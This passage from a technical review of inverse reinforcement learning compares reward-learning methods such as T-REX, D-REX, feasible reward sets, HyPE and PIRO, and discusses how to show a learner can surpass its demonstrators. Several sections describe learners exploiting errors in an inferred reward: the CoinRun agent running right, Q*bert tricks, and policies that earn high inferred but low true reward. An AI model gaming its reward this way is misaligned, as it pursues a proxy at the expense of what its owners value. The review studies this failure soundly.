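Brown and colleagues also compare T-REX with an earlier Atari system, DQfD+A, which combines demonstrations with about 3,400 comparisons collected during training. DQfD+A includes a margin loss that makes the demonstrator's actions look better than the alternatives, and they blame this loss for the system often performing well below the demonstrator. It surpassed its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's and so much harder to beat. DQfD+A scored higher than T-REX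 in four of the seven games for which both have results.

### Simulated robots

Each result on the simulated robots comes from five training runs and measures distance travelled. Brown and colleagues divided the demonstrations into sets of increasing quality.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst set | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
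| HalfCheetah, middle set | 45.0 | 61.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, best set | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst set | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, middle set | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, best set | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worse set | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, better set | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. On Hopper, it twice came close to the learner trained on the true reward. But GAIL also beat the best Hopper demonstration every time, without a ranking, so the ranking can explain only part of the gain on Hopper. T-REX's learners received a standard penalty for effort on top of the inferred reward, but that penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

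On Ant, better demonstrations did not help. T-REX travelled 7.3 with the better set, far less than the best demonstration's 54.6.

### Who provides the ranking?

A learner normally lacks the true score, so Brown and colleagues also collected rankings from paid online workers, who watched pairs of Atari demonstrations and chose the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their agreement with the true score ranged from 59% of pairs in Enduro to 88% in Breakout.

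With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games, but it scored almost nothing in Hero and Enduro, and its Pong score fell to −13. The accuracy of the judgements doesn't explain the pattern well. Compared with its scores under a perfect ranking, the learner did slightly better in Beam Rider, where only 63% of the judgements were right, and worse in Pong, where 80% were. Some of this may be noise, since each score is the best of three runs.

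In a more controlled test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs.

Demonstrations can sometimes be ranked without human judgement. Given robot demonstrations ranked by when the learning program produced them, T-REX did about as well in most cases as it did with the true ranking. Ranking by time assumes that the demonstrator improves with practice, and it reduces the work of labelling where that assumption holds.

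The demonstrations can also come from people. For five games, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of novice players, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of the games, scoring 20,000 points against 4,210 in Video Pinball, for example. It scored only 551 in Ms Pacman, against the best novice's 1,360, and nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Those two games, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several aims.

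### Does the inferred reward hold outside the demonstrated range?

To surpass its demonstrations, a T-REX learner must rely on the inferred reward for behaviour better than anything in the ranking. Brown and colleagues tested that reward by plotting inferred return against true return for trajectories of widely varying quality, including many much better than the best demonstration. If the reward extrapolates well, inferred return keeps rising with true return beyond the demonstrated range.

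They did so for HalfCheetah, Hopper and five of the Atari games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In all seven, the learner surpassed its best demonstration. The relationship was weaker for Ant, Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the reward favoured long games with close scores, apparently because the network had overfitted to the demonstrations.

Q\*bert is the odd case, with poor extrapolation but the largest improvement. The learner had found a repeatable way to score that was absent from the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. This trick happened to raise both the inferred reward and the true score. A learner can just as easily find a trick that raises only the inferred reward, particularly under long optimisation. The plots can't rule this out, because they cover only the trajectories someone chose to plot. They also require the true return,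 so nobody could draw them for a task without a known score.

### Rankings made by adding noise

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, D-REX beat the best demonstration in 8 of 9 tasks using a ranking it created itself. It clones the demonstrator's policy, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action, and ranks the less random runs higher. It then uses T-REX's loss to fit a reward function to that ranking.

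Self-supervised reward regression (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) also adds noise to an imitating policy. It fits a smooth curve relating performance to the noise level, then trains the reward to match that curve. The learner therefore uses how much performance falls as well as the ranking of the runs.

Both methods assume that random actions make behaviour worse, which is reasonable if the demonstrator is better than random. But noise may change the behaviour in a direction that doesn't match what the owner values. Suppose that purely random actions give the delivery robot scores of (0, 0), and that adding noise moves its scores there in a straight line from the demonstrator's (0.5, 0.5). Speed and care fall equally, so training from zero weights raises both weights equally, and the learner chooses the skilled policy.

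Now suppose random driving is fast but breaks almost everything, and scores (0.4, 0). Noise then lowers the care score five times as much as the speed score. The learner in effect treats the feature that noise damages more as the more important one, so it infers that care has five times the weight of speed. It then chooses the cautious policy and gains nothing for the owner.

Kim and colleagues note that the theory behind ranking methods gives a sufficient condition for improving on the demonstrator. A simple condition of this kind requires the inferred reward r̂ to be within e of the true reward r in every state. Two totals of the same policy then differ by at most e/(1 − γ). If the learner finds the best policy for r̂,

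J(learner, r) ≥ J(learner, r̂) − e/(1 − γ)

≥ J(best, r̂) − e/(1 − γ)

≥ J(best, r) − 2e/(1 − γ)

where "best" is the optimal policy for the true reward. The learner therefore surpasses any demonstrator who falls short of the optimum by more than 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, that is 0.2. If the policy step is imperfect, its own shortfall has to be added.

The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor. It does not establish whether a ranking will produce an accurate reward, and nobody can measure e without the true reward.

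### Assuming that mistakes are random

Boltzmann models, which include maximum entropy, assume that the demonstrator chooses better options more often. The probability of an option is proportional to

exp(β × value)

where β measures the demonstrator's reliability. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best option.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator took the best route, A, on 40% of trips and routes B and C on 30% each. With β = 1, this model gives A a reward higher than the others by log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. A learner that then chooses routes with the same probabilities only matches the demonstrator. Treating the variation between trips as error lets the learner surpass the demonstrator by always taking A, the route with the highest inferred reward.

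Now suppose a misleading road sign sends the demonstrator along B on 60% of trips, and along A and C on 20% each. The same calculation puts B ahead by 1.10, so the learner always takes B. It does worse than the demonstrator, who took the best route on one trip in five. More data would only make the learner more confident in B.

Human mistakes often follow a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann list overconfidence, the planning fallacy and forgetfulness among many systematic departures from rationality, and point out that repeated mistakes distort the results of a model that allows only for noise. The modeler also makes a normative assumption by requiring β to be positive, which excludes a demonstrator who prefers worse options. The data can't exclude such a demonstrator, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged.

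A more detailed error model can help if it describes the right errors. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an algorithm that plans only a few steps ahead, since the person may be doing the same. It can then recognise the aim behind a shortsighted action that fails, such as going to open a refrigerator without two free hands. The designer still has to know that failing to plan far enough ahead is the likely mistake.

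Using many demonstrators doesn't necessarily let a learner surpass them, even if their errors are random. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study demonstrators who each act optimally for slightly different reward weights, equal to the true weights plus random noise. A learner that matches the demonstrators' average features does about as well as one that follows a randomly chosen demonstrator, and Noothigattu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

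The proof uses a choice among three actions. One is the best, but the noise leads a third of the demonstrators to prefer each. A different set of true weights, with a different best action, produces the same split, so the learner can't tell which case it is in, even with unlimited demonstrations. This is a worst case. Noothigattu and colleagues also show that a learner can find the best action in problems with only one state, provided the data identify it and some strong assumptions hold.

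### Setting a limit on each demonstrator's error

Kim and colleagues' upper bound on a demonstrator's shortfall, ε, does not require a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Let d be the occupancy measure of a policy, scaled to add up to 1, and dₖ that of demonstrator k. A reward r is compatible with this demonstrator if

r·(d − dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every achievable d

These inequalities are linear in r. Setting εₖ to zero recovers Ng and Russell's requirement that the demonstrator be optimal. With a positive εₖ, another policy, including the learner's, can score up to εₖ more than the demonstrator.

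With several demonstrators, the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities. In the delivery example, if both weights are non-negative and add up to 1, requiring the first demonstrator to be at most 0.15 short limited the weight on speed to between 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose a second demonstrator, also at most 0.15 short, scores 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on care. The weight on speed must then be at least 0.5, so only the owner's weights, (0.5, 0.5), satisfy both limits, even though each demonstrator is worth only 0.50 under those weights.

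Kim and colleagues prove two results about when this works. Both assume that the declared limits are true and so never exclude a correct reward.

The first result applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. Under every remaining reward, the truly optimal policy then falls short of the best score by at most the mixture's distance from that policy plus the mixture's average ε.

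The second result applies even when no demonstrator is near-optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose limit is almost exact under some correct reward, and the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator must be larger under the wrong reward than under the correct one. The lead under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit, which rules that reward out. The second delivery demonstrator meets both conditions. Its limit of 0.15 is exact under the owner's weights, and the skilled policy's lead over it grows as weight moves from speed to care.

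Constant rewards satisfy every limit. To avoid them, Kim and colleagues choose the reward within the limits that gives the largest gap between the average demonstrator and a deliberately poor policy.

### Where the other methods fail

Because each limit applies separately, bad demonstrators can't outweigh a good one, however many there are. Kim and colleagues use this to construct an example in which maximum entropy fails. A good demonstrator takes the better of two actions, say, 95% of the time, while many bad ones always take the worse action. The declared limit is 0.05 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, and a limit of 1 excludes nothing.

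Maximum entropy adds up the evidence from all the demonstrators. Even if the good demonstrator is weighted as ten times as reliable as each bad one (β = 5 versus 0.5), twenty-two bad demonstrators are enough to put the worse action at least 0.5 ahead. Under the declared limits, the worse action can lead by at most about 0.05, however many bad demonstrators there are. The example assumes that each β is fixed before the reward step, so it does not cover methods that estimate reliability from the data.

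Their example against ranking is less convincing. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two almost always take the middle one, and one always takes the worst. The ranking only places the first three demonstrators above the last. Since two of the three comparisons involve the middle action, the pairwise loss puts all the reward on that action.

But the ranking leaves out the two comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling ones. With them included, the same loss puts all the reward on the best action, at least when the middling demonstrators take that action very rarely. The example shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead the learner, but T-REX normally uses a complete one. The feasible-set method also has an advantage here, because its input specifies that the best demonstrator makes no errors.

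### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues ran experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can serve as shortcuts. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

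| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows of results are more interesting because no single demonstrator was good. The feasible-set method combined what each of them knew, while maximum entropy barely improved. One weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would get a perfect zero, and only the rule for choosing among the remaining rewards guards against this. Kim and colleagues did not report the true reward of a learner trained on the inferred one. They also left out a ranking method, saying it did worse than the other two methods.

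The second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the model's inferred score was higher for a correct answer than for one with a single wrong tool.

A constant reward scores 50% on this test. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, because "unknown" filled most of its training data. The feasible-set method rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. But its deliberately poor policy answered "unknown" at every step, so the method, unlike maximum entropy, had direct information that "unknown" was bad. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the declared limits.

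### Where would the limits come from?

Both experiments used an ε of 0.1 for every demonstrator. In the grid, this included the demonstrator who knew one portal and the one who knew all twenty. The experiments therefore don't test the effect of estimating a separate limit for each demonstrator.

The choice of limits can matter a great deal. In the delivery example, limits of 0.15 leave only the owner's weights. Raising both limits to 0.20 allows any weight on speed from 0.25 to 1, including some under which the cautious policy is best. Lowering them to 0.14 leaves no weights. The designer can tell from an empty set that a limit is too low, but has no comparable sign when a limit is too high.

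Loose limits can also make extra demonstrators useless. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set if its limit ε is below α/n, where n is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of its time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. With 100 visited pairs and a share of 20%, the guarantee requires an ε below 0.002. A demonstrator with a larger ε may still narrow the set, but this condition doesn't guarantee it.

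Setting a true limit requires knowing roughly how good the best possible behaviour is. A company could estimate human raters' error rates by testing them on questions with known answers, but a task that nobody does well may have no comparable test. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and how badly the demonstrations violate the limits. As with early stopping, this helps only if the validation does not need the true reward.

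A ranking requires less knowledge, because someone can see that one delivery is better than another without knowing how good a delivery could be. The two kinds of information are also easy to combine, since Kim and colleagues show that comparisons between demonstrators can be added as further linear constraints. Suppose the delivery limits are at the looser 0.20, and the owner also prefers the delivery that scored 0.8 on speed and 0.4 on care to the one that scored 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on care. The weight on speed must then be above 0.4, and the skilled policy is best under all the remaining weights.

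## Do learners meant to surpass the demonstrator stay stable?

"Stable" can mean three things for a learner that trains on an inferred reward. Training stability means the reward and policy updates settle. Performance stability means the finished policy scores consistently. Reward reliability means a higher inferred reward still goes with a higher true reward when the learner behaves in ways that no demonstration contains. Training and performance stability matter little unless the policy also scores well, since a robot that always stands still has both.

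*Learn to Exceed* sets two goals for its inferred rewards. Training should converge to a final policy with stable performance, and good trajectories should earn more total inferred reward than bad ones. The first goal combines training stability with performance stability, and the two need different tests.

### What to measure

To test stability, we would train the learner several times with different random seeds and record its true score throughout each run. If training is stable, the scores level off and the changes to the reward shrink.

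Performance stability involves two kinds of spread. The spread over test episodes shows how much a single policy's score depends on where it starts and on luck, while the spread over training runs shows how much policies differ between repeats of the whole procedure.

Suppose a method's trained policies have average scores with a standard deviation of 50, and each policy's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 100. Testing one policy on 1,000 episodes estimates that policy's average with a standard error of about 3, but estimates the method's average across training runs with a standard error of about 50. Splitting the same 1,000 episodes among five separately trained policies cuts the error for the method's average to about 23. Tao and Cao's 1,000 starting states measure only the variation between episodes.

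Reporting the best of several runs biases scores upward. If scores are normally distributed with the spread above, the best of three runs would average about 42 points more than a typical run. Brown and colleagues' Atari scores for T-REX have this bias, though its size is unknown.

To test whether the inferred reward is reliable, we would save the policy at regular intervals and score each copy under both the inferred and the true reward. If the inferred score keeps rising while the true score falls, the learner has over-optimised the inferred reward.

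### How a learner and a reward chase each other

Suppose two corridors are equally good and the demonstrator uses each on half its trips. If the learner always goes left, the reward step can make the demonstrator score higher than the learner by rewarding the right-hand corridor. The policy step then sends the learner right on every trip, so the next reward step rewards the left-hand corridor.

Smaller steps make the switching gradual but do not stop it. Let x be how much more often the learner goes left than the demonstrator does, and w the extra inferred reward for going left. With a step size of 0.1, one round is

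new x = x + 0.1w

new w = w − 0.1x

If both lines use the old values, x² + w² grows by exactly 1% a round. The pair spirals outwards until x reaches its limit. Each full turn takes about 63 rounds and leaves the pair about 37% further from the balance point. If the reward step uses the new x instead, the pair circles indefinitely.

When the pair circles, x averages roughly zero over a full turn, so a mixture of the learner's policies can settle near the demonstrator even though no single policy does. The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire return such mixtures, but Tao and Cao's method keeps only its last policy.

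A small pull towards the demonstrator removes the oscillation. If each policy step also moves the learner 5% of the way back to the demonstrator's behaviour, the first line becomes

new x = 0.95x + 0.1w

and the pair now spirals inwards, by about 2% a round. Shrinking the reward w by 5% a round works equally well. The pull costs nothing here because both corridors are equally good, but it would draw a learner that had found a better route away from it.

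Ren and colleagues found signs of this chase in adversarial imitation. During the first 100,000 steps of practice, the reward step kept finding new differences between the learner and the demonstrator and increased the demonstrator's inferred lead, even as the learner slowly improved on the current reward. They also point out that the best policy can change completely from one reward to the next, which makes training unstable if the policy step searches for the best policy each time.

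### Training on the demonstrator's data as well

Ren and colleagues' remedy, described earlier, asks the policy step only to keep up with the demonstrator. They built two algorithms on this idea.

HyPE (hybrid policy emulation) adds equal numbers of new learner trajectories and demonstrator trajectories to the training data, then trains the policy on both. It also recalculates the rewards for old data whenever the reward function changes, which Ren and colleagues found improved performance. HyPER adds a learned model of the environment. The learner practises inside this model, starting from states the demonstrator visited, and uses the real environment mainly to check its policies and improve the model.

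The main experiments used four simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations for each. HyPE and the other methods without an environment model practiced for 1 million steps, and HyPER practiced for 150,000. Ren and colleagues trained HyPER with 5 seeds and the other methods with 10. HyPE and HyPER achieved the highest rewards, and their lead grew with task difficulty.

In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to navigate a large maze. The earlier interactive methods all scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but below behavioural cloning, and beat cloning only when the robot could also restart from demonstrated positions. HyPER beat cloning without such restarts in the real environment. HyPER also matched cloning's score with roughly a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed with restarts.

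With only 5 demonstrations per robot, HyPE still learned faster than the other methods without an environment model. HyPER did poorly, probably because 5 demonstrations were too few to learn an accurate model.

These results are better evidence about repeated training than a single run would be, but the error bars are easy to misread because they show standard errors of the average. The standard deviation between individual runs is about 3.2 times as large with 10 seeds and 2.2 times as large with 5, and it is more relevant to someone who plans to train a single robot.

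The remedy was one of several measures that kept training steady. Ren and colleagues also penalised steep changes in the reward network's output, lowered its learning rate over time, and usually updated it only once every 10,000 policy-training steps. On some tasks, HyPER also needed limits on the reward network's output and a running average of the policy's parameters. They applied several of these measures to the competing methods too, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much the demonstrator's data contributed to stability.

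Removing the alternation between reward and policy updates doesn't guarantee stability either. IQ-Learn represents both reward and policy with a single function, so neither has to keep adjusting to changes in the other. It still showed signs of unstable training on some robots in Ren and colleagues' experiments, which injected random actions. They suspect that it had trouble because it has to account for the environment's randomness indirectly.

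### Limiting how far the reward can move

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, tackle the reward step instead. They use policies that choose better actions more often, as in the Boltzmann models described earlier. For a reward r, let π_r be the best such policy, and let J include a bonus for randomness in the learner's choices. Up to a constant, the log-probability that π_r gives to the demonstrator's actions is

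J(demonstrator, r) − J(π_r, r)

A reward therefore explains the demonstrator well if the best policy for it barely outscores the demonstrator.

Changing the reward also changes the best policy, which makes this quantity awkward to maximise directly. Trust region reward optimisation, or TRRO, holds the old policy fixed for one reward step and chooses the r that maximises

J(demonstrator, r) − J(π_old, r) − C × max |r − r_old|

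The first two terms are the margin by which the demonstrator outscores the learner. The last term penalises the largest change to the reward for any state and action. The policy step then finds the best policy for the new reward.

Chen and colleagues prove that, if C is large enough, the probability of the demonstrator's behaviour never falls from one round to the next. They assume a finite number of actions, bounded rewards and a perfect policy step. They describe the result as the first formal guarantee of stability for inverse reinforcement learning.

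The guarantee covers how well the learner's policy predicts the demonstrator, not how much true reward the policy earns. A learner meant to surpass a flawed demonstrator could therefore improve steadily on this measure by reproducing the demonstrator's flaws.

The constant C is also so large that the best reward step is to leave the reward unchanged. If the reward changes by at most e for any state and action, the demonstrator's lead over the old policy can grow by at most 2e/(1 − γ). The penalty for that change is Ce, and Chen and colleagues' formula makes C larger than 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. The penalty therefore always exceeds the gain, and the probability never falls because nothing changes.

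For CartPole with γ = 0.9, Chen and colleagues calculate a C of about 111,374, although the demonstrator's lead can grow by at most 20 per unit of change in the reward. They acknowledge that C is often so large that the updates become too small. Training with this C gave a final score of 19.1, compared with 313.6 when the penalty could adjust during training. The learner trained with the fixed C still made some progress, perhaps because the program takes approximate gradient steps instead of finding the exact maximum. A penalty on the square of the change should allow small steps, because the error from holding the policy fixed also shrinks with the square of the change.

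The theorem does not cover the practical version, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), which replaces C with an adjustable weight. In the main experiments, the weight rises by half if the last reward step was more than 1.5 times a target distance, and falls by a third if the step was less than two-thirds of that distance.

Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on five simulated robots, with one demonstration for each. The table gives average true rewards over five training runs. "Maximum likelihood" is an earlier method that, like PIRO, maximises the probability of the demonstrator's behaviour but does not penalise changes to the reward.

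| Robot | Demonstrator | GAIL | HyPE | Maximum likelihood | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 2,801 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 718 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 1,479 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 2,594 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 6,473 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

PIRO beat the demonstrator on four of the five robots, by between 1% and 8%, although it is designed only to match the demonstrator. The paper's table doesn't include the spread over the five runs, so these small leads may be luck. On three maze tasks and a robot hand, PIRO beat every other method but reached only 24% to 77% of the demonstrator's score. Its learning curves were generally steadier than those of the other methods, though they fluctuated in the mazes.

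It is unclear how much of this came from the penalty. According to the listed settings, PIRO took one gradient step on the reward per round. That step starts from the old reward, where the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the penalty could not have affected the step. If the settings are accurate, PIRO's reward step in these experiments was essentially the same as the earlier maximum-likelihood method's, and PIRO's advantage came from something else, such as the policy training or the step sizes. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the target distance and the adjustment factors made little difference, which is consistent with this explanation. The CartPole test must have worked differently, since changing the penalty there changed the result.

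HyPE's scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In Chen and colleagues' tests, HyPE did far better than two other adversarial methods that it had also beaten in Ren and colleagues' tests, but it reached only 13% of the demonstrator's score on Humanoid. Chen and colleagues used one demonstration, whereas Ren and colleagues had used 64, and the training settings also differed. GAIL reached 9%, although it had outscored its Humanoid demonstrator in Ho and Ermon's experiments.

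### High inferred reward, low true reward

T-REX fixes the reward before policy training starts, so the policy doesn't have to adapt to a changing reward. Training is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but errors in the reward remain however long the learner trains.

One source of mistakes is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it occurs in reward learning. A well-known example of the resulting behaviour comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained on it can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. The delivery robot could fail similarly if all the higher-ranked recordings came from brightly lit corridors. A reward for bright light would then rank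 those recordings just as accurately as a reward for intact parcels.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this systematically for rewards learned from comparisons, the kind of data T-REX uses. Features that did not cause the preferences, noise in the preferences, and an incomplete view of the state all made the inferred reward worse. Policies trained on misidentified rewards moved away from the behaviour in the reward's training data, where they got high inferred reward but low true reward.

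A simple calculation shows how stronger optimisation can make the true score worse. Suppose the true scores of the available policies vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The inferred score adds a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar behaviour and 1 for unfamiliar behaviour. If everything is normally distributed, the expected true advantage of a policy is its apparent advantage multiplied by

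0.2² / (0.2² + error²)

On average, 80% of a policy's apparent advantage is real when its behaviour is familiar, and about 4% when it is unfamiliar. A familiar policy that appears 0.4 better than average is therefore expected to be about 0.32 better, while an unfamiliar one that appears 2.0 better is expected to be only about 0.08 better. A learner that maximises the inferred score will choose the unfamiliar policy.

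The damage comes from errors that grow as the learner leaves the demonstrated range, which it must do to surpass its demonstrations. If the errors were equally large everywhere, choosing the higher inferred score would still be right on average.

The 2026 chip-design study is a more recent warning. Chen and colleagues trained two rewards on expert layouts and measured each reward's accuracy by how often it scored the expert's position for a component above randomly chosen legal positions. The reward learned from comparisons was almost perfectly accurate on both chips used for training, but on one of them, the policy trained on it produced worse wiring and timing than the policy trained on the less accurate reward. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The reward learned from comparisons was also the less accurate of the two on a new chip that differed a lot from the training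 chip.

The accuracy test is easier for a reward to pass than policy training. The test uses random positions, most of which are probably bad in obvious ways, while the policy searches for the positions the reward rates highest. A reward can pass the test and still give its highest rating to a poor position that the test never sampled. But this single comparison between finished policies does not show whether the true quality fell during training.

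Some evidence points in the other direction. On a small grid, the reward that PIRO inferred closely matched the true one, and the learner's total was −8.48 against the expert's −9.24. A reward that PIRO inferred in a lunar landing game also trained a mostly successful policy after the designers added random wind. The wind test is useful because it changes the environment, but it does not require the learner to surpass the demonstrator's skill.

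### Why matching acts as a brake

In an alternating method, the demonstrations keep correcting the reward. If the learner earns a high inferred reward with a trick that the demonstrator does not use, the next reward step can widen the demonstrator's lead by lowering the reward for that trick. The learner then no longer gains from the trick, even if nobody knew that the reward was wrong.

The same correction penalises real improvements, as it did with the skilled delivery policy, and it would probably have penalised T-REX's winning trick in Q\*bert. The demonstrations contained neither behaviour, so they could not show that either was good.

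The size of the trade-off depends on how far the learner departs from the demonstrator. Let D be the total difference between their occupancy measures, and suppose the inferred reward is within e of the true one for every state and action. Then

true lead ≥ inferred lead − eD

If no true reward exceeds R in absolute value, the true lead is also at most RD. When D is zero, the learner has no true lead, and errors in the reward can't create a false one. With R = 1 and e = 0.05, a learner at D = 2 could lead by as much as 2, and errors in the reward could account for at most 0.1 of its inferred lead. With γ = 0.9, D can be as large as 20, which raises the possible error to 1. In practice the error could be larger still, because e is likely to grow outside the demonstrated range.

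This suggests limiting how far the learner can depart from the demonstrator, while still allowing some departure. Ren and colleagues mention one way to do this, which is to penalise the learner when its action probabilities differ greatly from those of a cloned policy. They warn that this can average different ways of behaving, as happened with Swamy's drone.

A learner that practises in a learned model of the environment also needs to be restrained because it can exploit errors in the model as well as in the reward. The usual remedy, called pessimism, penalises the learner for entering situations where the model is likely to be wrong. That penalty is difficult to design, so Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the model against the learner instead. The model must predict the recorded transitions accurately, but where there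 are no data it changes to make the learner's results worse, so the learner prepares for the worst outcome there.

Wei and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learner's score can differ from the demonstrator's. Like Abbeel and Ng's bound, it limits how much better the learner can do as well as how much worse. It assumes that the learner enters any given situation at most a fixed number of times as often as the demonstrator does. A learner that enters a situation the demonstrator never entered breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the improvements that matter most here.

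Zhao and colleagues' bonus for uncertain outcomes pushes the learner the opposite way. Both approaches can make sense, because a learner with access to the real environment can try an uncertain action and see what happens, while a learner limited to recordings cannot. But trying the action shows where it leads and not whether the owner likes the result, so exploration can correct the learner's model of the environment without correcting the inferred reward.

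Subdominance minimisation does not reward the learner for beating a demonstration by more than the margin, which removes the incentive to push a cost to an extreme value. It offers no protection if the features describe the task badly.

### How the methods compare

The methods designed to surpass the demonstrator, or to learn from demonstrators who are all flawed, have faced these tests only in part.

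| Method | Training stability | Performance stability | Reward reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire's game | Proof for the mixture of policies | No spread reported | Guarantee holds only if the features and signs are right |
| *Learn to Exceed* | No test reported | Spread over 500 or 1,000 test episodes; no repeated training | Inferred rewards look sensible on simple tasks; no scores tracked during training |
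| Subdominance minimisation (Shah and colleagues) | Needs a good starting policy, or the slopes can fall to zero | Averages over three training runs | On Hopper, dominance ranked three methods in the reverse order of their true reward |
| T-REX | No alternation, since the reward is fixed first | Five training runs on robots; best of three on Atari | Inferred return followed true return well on seven tasks and less well on four |
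| Feasible reward sets (Kim and colleagues) | No alternation, since the reward is fixed first | No true score reported for a trained learner | Checked on 20 grid maps and one arithmetic task |

T-REX has the most direct evidence on reward reliability, although its plots do not follow a single learner through training.

Even studies that repeat training use only a few runs. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three runs has a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With five runs, the upper limit is still almost three times the estimate. Three runs with similar scores are therefore weak evidence that a fourth would score similarly.
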